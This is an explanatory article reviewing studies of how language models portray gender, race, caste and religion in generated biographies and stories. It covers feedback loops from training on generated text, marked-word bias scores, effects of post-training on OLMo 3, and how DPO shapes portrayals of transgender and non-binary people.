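Squaring the differences stops a gap that favours men in one profession from cancelling a gap that favours women in another. A second bias score, from a test called SoFA, measures how much the probability of a stereotype changes with the gendered group it mentions, adjusted for how common the words for each group are.

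Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The researchers also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects with four options per question.

| Round | Gender gap, seeded | SoFA bias, seeded | Perplexity, seeded | Exam score, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | Recognition accuracy, few-shot |
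|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.18 | 0.509 | 16.07 | 42.14% | 13.18 | 80.05% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 0.649 | 13.60 | 41.97% | 16.36 | 78.76% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 0.758 | 12.83 | 39.54% | 18.82 | 78.87% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 0.829 | 12.07 | 35.54% | 15.64 | 77.84% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 0.895 | 11.47 | 33.82% | 13.93 | 76.53% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 1.020 | 10.55 | 32.08% | 13.45 | 71.66% |

With seeded generation, the gender gap grew by almost half and the SoFA score doubled. Perplexity improved, so a developer watching only that measure would have missed both increases. The researchers calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model can easily predict text it wrote itself.

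The exam score also fell, but seemingly because of repeated training on a narrow kind of text. In a control run that used only the human-written biographies, the score fell to 34.57 percent, while the gender gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points. The first round on human text widened the gap from 10.3 points to 13.2. Further rounds on human text did not widen it beyond that, but rounds on generated text did.

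With few-shot generation, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell almost to where it began. Meanwhile, recognition accuracy dropped to 71.66 percent, and the exam score dropped to 24.63 percent, about what random guessing achieves. A failing model makes more mistakes on both men and women, which narrows the gap without making the model less biased. The SoFA score ended at 0.714, still well above its starting point.

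The researchers also tried starting each round from the earlier model instead of the latest one, so that changes could not build up in one model over successive rounds. The gap still reached 18.34 points with seeded generation and 19.66 with few-shot generation. Training on generated biographies was therefore enough to widen the gap, even without continuously retraining the same model.

The gap between men and women widened sharply for some professions. The model initially recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and this difference grew to 43 points after five seeded rounds. For attorneys, the advantage for men grew from 21 to 49 points. But the gap for physicians went from 5 to 44 to 12 points in three successive rounds, so the figures for single professions are noisy. The results on one further test, CrowS-Pairs, also went against the overall trend. The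 model preferred the stereotypical sentence 57.8 percent of the time before the seeded rounds and 55.6 percent after them.

The study shows what can happen, but it does not estimate what happens in commercial systems. Qwen2.5-0.5B is tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not filter its biographies as a careful developer would. They tested only English text and two genders. They also measured how the model recognises and scores people, not how its biographies portray them. The paper does print one example, about a dietitian. The human-written version mentions Pilates, Italian cooking and her four children, while the model's third-round version is mostly a list of clinical posts and specialisms. If that is typical, the biographies also became more alike.

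### What the generator passes on

A developer who fills a gap with generated examples also adds the generator's portrayal of the group. Suppose 60 percent of the 200 biographies of women in the hypothetical collection are caring biographies. The developer adds 600 generated biographies of women, and the generator exaggerates the caring share to 70 percent. The women's overall rate rises to 67.5 percent, and the next generator learns from the enlarged collection. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls this effect bias inheritance. The paper studies it for gender and culture across ten tasks and describes the results as complex.

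New human data can limit the drift. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that a higher share of human-labelled examples makes such loops more stable, and Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved a more general result. In their setting, every round adds new human data and new generated data, and the developer keeps everything. Let α be the human share of each round's new data, and let p describe how quickly the model would learn from human data alone. After t rounds, the distance between the model's output and the human data is at most proportional to

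t^(−min(p, α))

with a small correction when p and α are equal. If p is 0.4 and half of the new data is human, reducing this limit tenfold takes about 300 times as many rounds. If only a fifth is human, it takes 100,000 times as many.

However, the model approaches whatever the human data contains, including its stereotypes. Wang and colleagues show that a model can recover from an early bias if the human data improves over time, but this still requires finding better human data.

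Developers can also constrain the generator. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes training generators under a fairness rule so that they produce fair data from unfair data. It also warns that a dataset can seem fair and still lead to unfair predictions. Someone has to write the rule, and it is much easier to write one for a group's share of the data than for how the group is portrayed.

### Diversity without people

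In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) object that synthetic data can make a dataset look inclusive without making it so, which they call diversity-washing. One of their examples is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 artificial faces. Microsoft made the faces from scans of 511 people, including only 30 Black men and even fewer Black women. Software then varied the hair, expressions and clothing. The dataset can contain thousands of Black faces, but they all derive from a few dozen people and a designer's choice of hairstyles.

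Norman encountered a related problem while generating faces to test police face recognition. He asked a commercial program to randomise race, and it returned mostly white faces. The set had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance.

Generating many pictures from a few originals can make a model worse. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, Gupta and Brown (2026) added generated pictures of eight cat breeds that had only 20 or 50 training photographs each. An older type of generator produced clusters of near-identical pictures, which widened a classifier's accuracy gap between common and rare breeds from 12.8 to 15.4 points. A version of Stable Diffusion narrowed the gap to 11.1 points, but that improvement could be due to chance.

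Whitney and Norman's other objection concerns consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data, and its cases often rest on missing consent. A company that trains on artificial faces can avoid seeking consent from the people it wants to represent. The software that generates the faces still depends on real people's scans or photographs, but regulators will find these harder to trace. The groups also lose a say in how the data portrays them. This is close to Hoffmann's worry about inclusion, except that here a company can claim to include a group without involving any of its members.

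Whitney and Norman write mainly about face recognition, and they identify risks without measuring how common those risks are. They also don't reject synthetic data. They note its use in medicine and finance, where real records are too sensitive to share, and they defend Norman's artificial faces because he needed to check claims about police technology and had no suitable real faces.

Synthetic examples are also useful when a model is learning something with a clear right answer, such as the grammar of "xe" in the experiment by Ovalle and colleagues. Portrayal, unlike grammar, depends on who creates the example, and Whitney and Norman suggest that groups could generate synthetic data about themselves. Members would then choose the hairstyles and clothes, and could reject inaccurate pictures.

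## Biographies in which women became the majority

Post-training may have changed how often women appear in text about work. Older language models tended to portray engineers and surgeons as men, while many newer ones often portray them as women even when the user hasn't mentioned gender. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the way models describe women had also changed.

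The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They gave each model two prompts for each of 63 occupations, from plumber to pathologist. One prompt asked for a persona, a profile of an imagined person, and the other asked for a biography-style description. Neither mentioned gender. The researchers then repeated both prompts but asked for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. These texts served as a reference for how the same model writes about women when the prompt asks for one.

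### Who appeared

To measure each group's share, Mickel and colleagues had every model write 200 texts per occupation without a stated gender, 100 for each prompt. They counted a text as about a woman if words such as "she", "her" and "Ms." outnumbered words such as "he", "his" and "Mr.", and as about a man if the reverse was true. They dropped texts in which neither kind was more common. This method was right for more than 99.6 percent of texts with a stated gender. Without a stated gender, it could classify 98 percent of Llama 3.1's texts and 94 percent of GPT-4o-mini's, but only 80 percent of GPT-3.5's.

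On average, all three models wrote more biographies of women than of men. Women were the majority even in most of the occupations that men dominate in the United States. The shift toward women was larger in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 than in GPT-3.5, which still showed few women in many male-dominated occupations.

These results match neither labour statistics, which would produce few female engineers, nor parity, which would make half of all nurses men. The models also added women to occupations where women were already the majority. For nurses, secretaries, therapists and four other occupations, the standard errors in the paper are exactly zero for all three models, so the gender never varied, and evidently every one of these people was a woman. Although writing about more female engineers may weaken a stereotype, the absence of male nurses strengthens the stereotype that nurses are women.

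Women's share of the biographies rose mostly in office, hospital and laboratory jobs and hardly changed in blue-collar ones. Women remained rare among plumbers, carpenters, janitors and technicians, and the paper's standard errors imply that they made up about 1 percent or less of the carpenters and plumbers in every model's biographies.

Non-binary people were almost absent. They appeared in none of the texts by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, and in GPT-4o-mini's texts they were missing from 35 of the 63 occupations. Their share exceeded 1.6 percent, roughly their share of the US population, in only 12 occupations. The sorting rule may undercount them slightly, because it counts a person as non-binary only if the text contains "non-binary", "nonbinary" or "they/them". It misses biographies that refer to someone only as "they", which may include some of the GPT-3.5 texts that the rule couldn't classify.

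The figures for individual occupations are less precise than the paper suggests. With 200 texts, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Mickel and colleagues report errors below 0.3 points, apparently because they divided by the number of texts instead of its square root. The mistake matters little for an average over 63 occupations, but a gap of a few points between two occupations could easily be due to chance.

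### Finding the words that mark a group

The researchers next compared the words that each model used about women and men. They adapted a method from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), which had compared models' descriptions of people from stated groups. The name comes from linguistics, where a marked form departs from the default. English speakers say "female surgeon" more often than "male surgeon" because they tend to assume that a surgeon is a man. Marked words are statistically more frequent in text about one group than another.

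The method starts with the odds of each word in each group's texts, adjusted with counts from a reference collection:

odds of a word = (a + p) / (n + N − a − p)

Here a is how often the word occurs in the group's texts, p is how often it occurs in the reference collection, and n and N are the total numbers of words in each. Adding the reference counts keeps a rare word from looking important because of one or two chance uses. The method then compares the two groups:

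z = (log odds for women − log odds for men) / √( 1/(a for women + p) + 1/(a for men + p) )

A word marks women if z is at least 1.96.

Suppose a model writes 20,000 words about women and 20,000 about men, and uses "resilience" 60 times about women and 20 times about men. The reference collection contains "resilience" 20 times in 10,000 words. The adjusted odds are then about twice as high for women, and z is 3.6, so the word marks women. If all three counts were a tenth as large, the odds would still be about twice as high, but z would be only 1.1, so the difference could be chance and the word wouldn't count as marking women.

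Cheng and colleagues used the generated texts themselves as the reference. Mickel and colleagues found that this often flagged common words, such as "one" and "been" as marking women in texts about software engineers. They therefore mixed the generated texts with the Brown corpus, a standard collection of general English, which they gave 85 percent of the weight. They also rescaled the reference counts until common words were no longer flagged, a step they call calibration.

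The calibration makes the word lists easier to read but also less neutral. The researchers compared lists for software engineers and chose the mixture that removed common words and names while preserving differences related to gender. A method tuned to preserve such differences will tend to find them. The lists are therefore better evidence of which words differ than of how large the overall difference is. Some words will also appear on the lists by chance, because the method tests thousands of them.

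### Turning the words into a score

Lists of marked words are hard to compare across dozens of occupations, so Mickel and colleagues reduced them to one number, the Subset Representational Bias Score. For each occupation, the score uses four lists of marked words, with pronouns removed: one for women and one for men when the prompt doesn't state a gender, and one for each when it does.

The score uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The distance between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. To compare two lists, the researchers find the nearest word in the second list for each word in the first, then average those distances:

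CH(C, T) = average over words c in C of the smallest distance from c to any word in T

The score for a list S is the difference between two such averages:

score(S) = CH(S, words for stated women) − CH(S, words for stated men)

A negative score means the words in S are closer to those the model uses when prompted for a woman, and a positive score means they are closer to those it uses when prompted for a man.

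The following example uses eight words that marked women or men in GPT-4o-mini's texts about engineers, but the distances are invented. The rows are words from texts without a stated gender, and the columns are words from texts with a stated gender.

| | "awards" (stated women) | "underserved" (stated women) | "open-source" (stated men) | "venture" (stated men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "empowered" (women) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
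| "young" (women) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "startup" (men) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "technical" (men) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For the women's words, the smallest distances to the stated women's list are 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.5. The smallest distances to the stated men's list are 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.75. The women's score is therefore 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The men's words average 0.7 from the stated women's list and 0.3 from the stated men's list, so their score is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the model wrote the same biographies for everyone and chose the pronouns at random, any marked words would arise by chance, and the two scores should be about equal.

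Because the score is an average, it doesn't show how many words differ or how often they occur. An occupation with five marked words can have the same score as one with 200. The score also doesn't show whether a difference is degrading or harmless.

### How the models described women and men

To compare portrayals, Mickel and colleagues generated texts for each occupation and prompt until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They skipped any occupation in which either gender made up less than 10 percent of the texts, which left fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations. The portrayal results therefore leave out the most gender-segregated jobs, including nursing and plumbing, and don't cover non-binary people.

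In every remaining occupation and every model, the women's score was negative and the men's score was higher. The average gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ for each model. So when a model writes about a doctor without instructions about gender, the women it describes resemble those it describes when asked to write about a woman, rather than a standard doctor with a randomly assigned pronoun.

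This result is less surprising given how language models generate text. A biography usually opens with a name, and the model generates each later word based on the earlier ones. Once GPT-3.5 has named a surgeon Sarah, it writes the rest almost as if the prompt had asked for a woman. Training the model to produce "Sarah" more often doesn't necessarily change what it then writes about her.

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the scores for women and men moved further apart on average. The evidence for this change is only moderate (p = 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men) and comes from two models by one company. Because the score compares each model with its own texts about stated women and men, a wider gap means that texts with and without a stated gender have become more alike, not that the descriptions have become more demeaning. Mickel and colleagues report that similarity rose by 100 percent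 for software engineers, cooks and chefs, but this percentage is hard to interpret because the starting score may have been close to zero.

The researchers sorted all the marked words into 1,500 clusters by meaning to see what the differences were about. About 90 percent of the clusters leaned clearly towards one gender, but this is weak evidence by itself because the analysis included only words that already marked women or men. The 30 clusters that leaned clearly and recurred in at least three occupations in every model are more informative, and most of them marked women. One contained "woman" and "female", while no equivalent cluster for men met the criteria. This suggests that the models still treat men as the default even when they write about more women.

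An earlier version of the study, from March 2025, used categories that the researchers put together by hand. Some of the study's best-known findings appear only in that version.

| | More typical of texts about women | More typical of texts about men |
|---|---|---|
| Final version, automatic clusters | Empathy, yoga, awards, inspiration, passion, diversity, advocacy | Sports, including basketball |
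| First version, categories made by hand | Care, empathy, appearance, mental health, the environment, resilience, academic success, yoga | Soccer, basketball, golf, family |

In the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues found that words such as "married", "children" and "parents" were associated with men in more occupations than with women, contrary to the usual stereotype. They suggest that developers may have deliberately weakened the link between women and family. If so, developers can change what a group is associated with as well as how often it appears, at least for stereotypes they have thought of. But nobody has confirmed this explanation, and the final version of the paper doesn't report the result.

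The results from the hand-made categories deserve less confidence. Some categories overlapped, so "compassionate" and "empathetic" counted as both empathy and advocacy. The finding about appearance also has clear exceptions, such as Llama 3.1's marked words for male software engineers, which include "beard", "hair", "tall" and "jeans". The final version's clusters depend less on the researchers' expectations and confirm the results for empathy, yoga and sports.

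The full word lists for software engineers show the pattern more clearly than any category. In GPT-4o-mini's texts, with and without a stated gender, the words that mark women include "barriers", "male-dominated", "imposter", "syndrome", "mentorship" and "diversity". Those that mark men include "code", "programming", "gaming", "startup" and "cycling". "MIT", "PhD" and "TensorFlow" (a machine-learning tool) also mark women, so the women are not portrayed as less accomplished. But their biographies focus more often than the men's on being a woman in technology, and less often on the technology itself.

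### Stereotypes that sound like praise

Few of the words that mark women are insults, but Cheng and colleagues argued in *Marked Personas* that even compliments such as "resilient," "inspiring" and "passionate" can do harm. Praising someone's strength in the face of poverty or discrimination presents those conditions as a test of character and takes attention away from whoever could change them. The argument draws on research about the "Strong Black Woman" stereotype, which holds that Black women can bear any burden. People who believe this may offer Black women less help, and women who try to live up to it may not ask for any.

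Mickel and colleagues extend the argument to women at work. Stories about inspirational women tend to credit individual effort, which suggests that other women could succeed by trying harder. Words about diversity and advocacy make women responsible for fixing their own workplaces. Women and members of minorities already do much of the unpaid mentoring and committee work in universities, and biographies that treat this as natural may reinforce the expectation that they will do it. The final version also cites a study of passion by He, Jachimowicz and Moore (2024). According to its title, passion "penalizes women" when employers identify people with high potential.

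One objection is that these descriptions are often true. Many female surgeons have faced discrimination, and a biography that left it out could be less accurate and less respectful. The first version of the paper itself includes a warning that methods for reducing differences between groups can erase the history of inequality. Another objection is that the argument is hard to refute, because critics would also have called it a stereotype if models had used words about awards and achievement mainly for men.

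Mickel and colleagues partly answer both objections by locating the problem in the pattern across many texts. One biography of a resilient surgeon is unproblematic, but a model that usually gives women this story and seldom gives it to men is following a formula. On this view, the remedy for the advocacy theme is to portray men as mentors and advocates too, without removing the theme from women's biographies. The argument is stronger for some words than for others. In a short biography, sentences about overcoming barriers leave less room for what an engineer has built, but it is harder to see the harm in a model often mentioning yoga when it describes female accountants.

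### Whether a difference in wording is a harm

The study counts words, and a difference in words isn't automatically a harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) separates what a system does from its effect in the world, and defines representational harm as an effect. The harm occurs when an output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, in which some groups have more power, status or resources than others. By that definition, a marked word is at most a possible cause of harm.

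If readers of thousands of biographies come to see men as the people who write code, then using "code" for men and "diversity" for women supports a hierarchy in a well-paid profession. If they only come to expect that women do yoga and men cycle, the effect on anyone's status is probably small. Both cases count the same in the bias score. Mickel and colleagues rely on earlier social science to argue that particular words are harmful, and they did not test how readers respond.

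Their warning that more women could mean more harmful portrayals depends on the same point and on how often the stereotypes occur, since a fall in their rate could offset the rise in women's share. The study reports which words mark women but not what share of the biographies contain a stereotype, and it has no comparable texts from models older than GPT-3.5. It gives good reason to think that stereotypes persisted as women's share rose, but it doesn't show how much the number of stereotypes grew.

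In the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that companies should avoid trying to reduce bias for fear of making things worse.

### Whether developers caused the change

Mickel and colleagues suspect that companies raised women's share on purpose. Their main evidence is the contrast with earlier research, which found that GPT-2 linked more occupations to men than to women and that GPT-3 matched male-dominated occupations with men. They acknowledge that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini, so they can't confirm the cause. The comparison is also imperfect because most of the earlier studies had a model complete a fixed sentence or choose between pronouns, and a model may behave differently when it writes a whole biography.

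A model with public training data allows a better test. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI released a copy from each stage of training. They asked four of these copies to write stories about people in 15 occupations, without stating a gender. The first copy had no post-training. The second had learned from example answers, the third also from pairs of better and worse answers, and the fourth also from tasks that a program can mark.

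| Copy of OLMo 3 | Odds of a female character, compared with the first copy | Women's share if the first copy's were 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on example answers | 2.31 times | 70% |
| Also trained on pairs of answers | 2.77 times | 73% |
| Also trained on automatically marked tasks | 3.14 times | 76% |

The last column is an illustration, since the first copy's actual share varied by occupation. Women's share rose at every stage, including the last, which rewards correct answers to tasks that need not involve gender. The first increase is less certain than the later ones because the first copy can't follow instructions, so the researchers had to word its prompt differently.

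The data for the example answers doesn't explain the rise. Gadhia and colleagues searched its 2.1 million examples and found only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones. When an example mentioned one of the 15 occupations, the person was usually a man. A developer who inspected the data would have expected more male characters, if anything. In nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers chose from, women's share was already higher in the first copy's output than in US labour statistics, so part of the lean toward women predates post-training.

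These results weaken the inference that a majority of women must reflect a deliberate decision, although they don't rule out such a decision at OpenAI or Meta. The study by Mickel and colleagues shows that a group can be well represented in a model's output and still be portrayed harmfully. But nobody varied the number of women in the training data of the three models they tested, so the study can't show how adding a million varied biographies of women would have affected the portrayal.

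### Newer models and other audits

Several other studies found a majority of women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten models on 106 occupations and reports that women typically made up 65 to more than 80 percent of the characters. At least 80 percent of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only 5. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of 41 occupations, found a smaller excess of women on average. The excess of men was largest among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, which fits the result for blue-collar work.

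Women aren't always the majority, though. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) examined 360 stories about nine professions by GPT-3.5, one of the models that Mickel and colleagues tested, and counted 172 about women, slightly less than half. The choice of professions may explain the difference, since a list with more mechanics and fewer therapists will produce fewer stories about women. Results also differ between two recent OpenAI models. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, reports that 60 percent of the protagonists in GPT-5.4's stories were women, while 60 percent in GPT-5 Mini's were men.

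There is less evidence on how newer models portray women. Gadhia and colleagues measured how varied OLMo 3's stories were. When the prompt stated a gender, post-training made the stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the gain was 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage and no longer statistically significant after the later ones. This is a form of homogenisation relative to men, since the female characters remained more alike.

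When the model chose the gender itself, that contrast largely disappeared, and occupation accounted for most of the variation in style. This is compatible with the finding that women in GPT-4o-mini's texts differ from men even when nobody asks for a woman, because the two studies measured different things. Gadhia and colleagues compared the stories' variety, tone and vocabulary range, and two sets of stories can match on all of these while one is about overcoming barriers and the other is about writing code.

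None of these studies applies the Subset Representational Bias Score to the leading models of late 2026. Mickel and colleagues have published their code and texts, so the main work in repeating the test would be generating about 1,000 texts for each occupation and prompt. More would be needed for models that almost always write about the same gender, which are also the models in which the portrayal of the rarer gender is hardest to study.

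## Generated text about other groups and in other settings

The studies that found a female majority mostly asked models to write about people at work and counted the women and men. Users also ask for bedtime stories and wedding scenes, in which race, caste or religion may matter as much as gender. If models had become fairer in general, those texts should be fairer too.

### Race in 41 occupations

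*Generating the Modal Worker*, the audit that found a modest excess of women, also covered race. The researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium to profile a person in a given US occupation, such as a librarian, including the person's gender, ethnicity, salary and biography. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model (1,000 from DeepSeek) and compared them with US labour statistics.

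On average, the share of Hispanic workers was 17 percentage points higher in the profiles than in the workforce, and the share of Asian workers was 12 points higher. The share of Black workers was 9 points lower, and the share of white workers was 31 points lower.

The figure for white workers is partly an artefact of double counting. The labour statistics count someone who is both Hispanic and white in both groups, while the models almost always gave a person one label. The four differences add up to −11 points instead of zero, which is roughly the size of the double counting. Even if all 11 points came from the figure for white workers, their share would still be about 20 points too low.

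Black workers make up a smaller share of a typical occupation in the audit, about 11 percent, but the audit's main regression estimates imply that they make up less than half a percent of each model's profiles. Those estimates give less weight to exceptions, such as the security guards and bus drivers that GPT-4 portrayed as Black.

The profiles also have something in common across groups, which is that a model tends to settle on one kind of person for each job. In the typical occupation, every profile by DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender. The researchers measured this with entropy:

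entropy = − sum over groups of p × log₂ p

Here p is a group's share. With two genders, entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90:10 split and 0 if everyone is the same gender. The workforce averaged 0.66 across occupations, while the models ranged from 0.15 (Mistral) to 0.45 (Gemini).

The chosen gender wasn't always the stereotypical one. Women are 23 percent of American chefs but were the majority of chefs in all four models' profiles. In Gemini's profiles, 85 percent of software developers were women, compared with 20 percent in the workforce.

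Gemini also came close to the workforce's racial variety, with an entropy of 1.26 against about 1.3. But entropy measures only how evenly groups are mixed, not which groups they are. A developer who checked only the variety of the output would have missed that Gemini produced very few Black workers in most jobs and that 99.9 percent of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

The researchers compared salaries but didn't analyse the biographies, so the audit contains little about portrayal. Across the occupations the researchers could compare, American men earned a median of $7,592 more than women, while the median gap was zero in the profiles from three of the four models. Whether that removes a stereotype about women's worth or hides a real inequality depends on what the profiles are for.

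The same model can produce different results on different tasks. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people based on answers to a personality test. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote mostly about women in the biographies that Mickel and colleagues studied, but it produced more men in this task. About 29 percent of the people GPT-4o invented were non-binary, while the biographies by the smaller GPT-4o-mini included almost no non-binary people.

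### Talking animals in children's stories

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), which the University of Washington publicised in August 2026, is a study of AI-generated stories about talking animals. The researchers gave six models the opening of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They generated 23,800 stories using seven animals, four destinations and several randomness settings, then used a program to identify which pronouns referred to the animal.

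Only 2.2 percent of the animals were female. The researchers compared this with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people, mostly readers of a data journalism site, continued almost the same story. The last column of the table leaves out animals without a gender.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
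| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People in the survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The paper's headline comparison, that models were six times less likely than people to imagine a female animal, is slightly unfair because the people wrote only about a trip to the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8 percent of animals were female, about a fifth of the share in people's stories, and 31.6 percent were male, also a lower share than in people's stories. So in that setting, the models used neutral wording more often than people did, rather than making more animals male.

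Finkley and colleagues blame an over-reliance on neutrality. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis about companies whose models researchers can examine only from outside. It is plausible, but neutral wording can't fully explain the shortage of female characters. About 8 percent of the gendered animals in the river stories were female. If models had replaced "he" and "she" with "it" equally often, that share would have been a quarter, as in the survey. OLMo 3, the most neutral model, also came closest to the human balance. "It" is also ordinary English for an animal, so its use needn't reflect any safety measure.

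The contrast with biographies is clearest for OLMo 3, because researchers have tested its 7-billion-parameter version on both kinds of text. Post-training tripled the odds of a female character in the stories about workers that Gadhia and colleagues studied, but in the study by Finkley and colleagues, only 135 of the model's 4,200 animal characters were female. The two studies used different prompts, and Finkley and colleagues did not test human characters, so the contrast may not be due only to the characters being animals. It still rules out a general tendency to make characters female.

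### Caste and religion in Indian stories

A majority can also crowd out other groups in stories that aren't about work. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers read every story and compared the castes and religions with official population figures.

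Indian law groups disadvantaged communities into Scheduled Castes, which include Dalits, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Everyone else belongs to the "General" castes, which have the highest social standing. In birth stories, the General castes' share exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In stories about death, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were over-represented for every ritual in every state.

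The researchers also tested whether a mild request would help. They showed GPT-4 Turbo its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one, without saying what should differ. The results varied by state:

- In Rajasthan, asking for "another" birth story pushed the General castes below their population share, while asking for "a different" one brought all four groups close to theirs.
- In Uttar Pradesh, the General castes remained over-represented in birth stories, by as much as 43 points.
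- Hindus remained over-represented in three states. In Odisha, stories about other religions became more common, but few of them were about Muslims.

Naming the group in the prompt does work, as Seth and colleagues acknowledge, but then the user has to think of it.

More variety in who appeared didn't always improve the portrayals. Many of the additional stories from Odisha described a "tribal" ritual without naming a tribe. GPT-4 Turbo invented 18.2 percent of the caste names in the Odisha stories, compared with 2.4 to 4.9 percent in stories from the other states.

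Weddings between castes were also far more common in the stories than in real life. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model assigns each partner's caste independently. The chance of a mixed couple would then be the sum of p × (1 − p) over the caste groups, where p is each group's share. With three groups at 30, 50 and 20 percent, that is 62 percent. The observed rates roughly fit this formula. A model that inserts caste labels into a standard wedding story would produce this pattern, without reflecting that many families still treat such marriages as taboo.

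*AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 favour dominant castes such as Brahmins. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of matchmaking, found that caste affected how models rated potential partners even when the models were told to ignore it.

### Whether the winner takes all

Seth and colleagues propose that GPT-4 Turbo has a "winner-takes-all" quality, in which a small majority in the training data becomes a near-total majority in the output. One way to express the idea is:

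output share = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Here p is a group's share of the relevant training text, and k is how strongly the model favours the more likely option. With k = 1, the output matches the data. With k = 5, a group that makes up 60 percent of the text would appear in 88 percent of the stories.

Under such a rule, a developer could add many examples with almost no visible result, then overshoot. Suppose Muslim weddings make up 10 percent of the relevant text and a developer triples their share to 30 percent. With k = 5, they would still appear in only about 1.4 percent of stories, but if their share passed 50 percent, they would suddenly become the usual case. The occupations in which a model gave everyone the same gender fit this pattern.

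The study can't establish the account, though, because OpenAI hasn't released the training data. Seth and colleagues argue that sources such as Wikipedia contain plenty of text about Indian Muslims, so scarcity can't explain their near-absence from the model's output. But the total amount matters less than the share of text resembling the prompt that describes Muslims. If 97 percent of English texts about birth rituals in Uttar Pradesh describe Hindu families, a model that matched the proportions in its data would produce the same skew. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar problem with Stable Diffusion, where most of the apparent amplification disappeared once they matched captions to prompts.

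The explanation that models choose whatever is most likely also needs refining, because the researchers used a randomness setting of 1, at which a model samples from its own probabilities without making likely words even likelier. Any exaggeration must therefore already be in those probabilities, perhaps because post-training narrowed them.

Researchers could test this properly with open models by counting the religions in matching passages of the training text and comparing those shares with the output before and after post-training. Gadhia and colleagues cite a study by Thaler and colleagues (2026) that did something similar for gender and occupation in an earlier OLMo model. It found that the model exaggerated the skew in its training data before post-training, and that post-training reduced the disparities but preserved the stereotypes. Nobody appears to have done this for caste or religion.

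### Transgender and non-binary people after preference training

Post-training can also make a portrayal worse. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model, and discourages it from moving too far away. In the ideal case, for two possible answers A and B:

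odds of A over B after training = odds before × exp( (reward for A − reward for B) / β )

The reward reflects how strongly the preference data favours an answer, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model it started from. A bias in the reference model can remain after training. Suppose the reference model is three times as likely to continue "Alex is genderfluid and" with a story of rejection as with an ordinary day. If the preference data favours neither, the rewards are equal and the odds stay at three to one.

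Preference data often contains little about such subjects. The researchers searched the three datasets used to train their models and found 1,043 examples mentioning transgender or non-binary people in one, 250 in another and 12 in the third. Some were hostile, including arguments from Reddit about transgender athletes. In one dataset, the preferred answer to a request for insults could contain insults, perhaps because the rejected answer was worse. When a model is first trained to imitate only the preferred answers, that training leaves out the comparison with the rejected ones.

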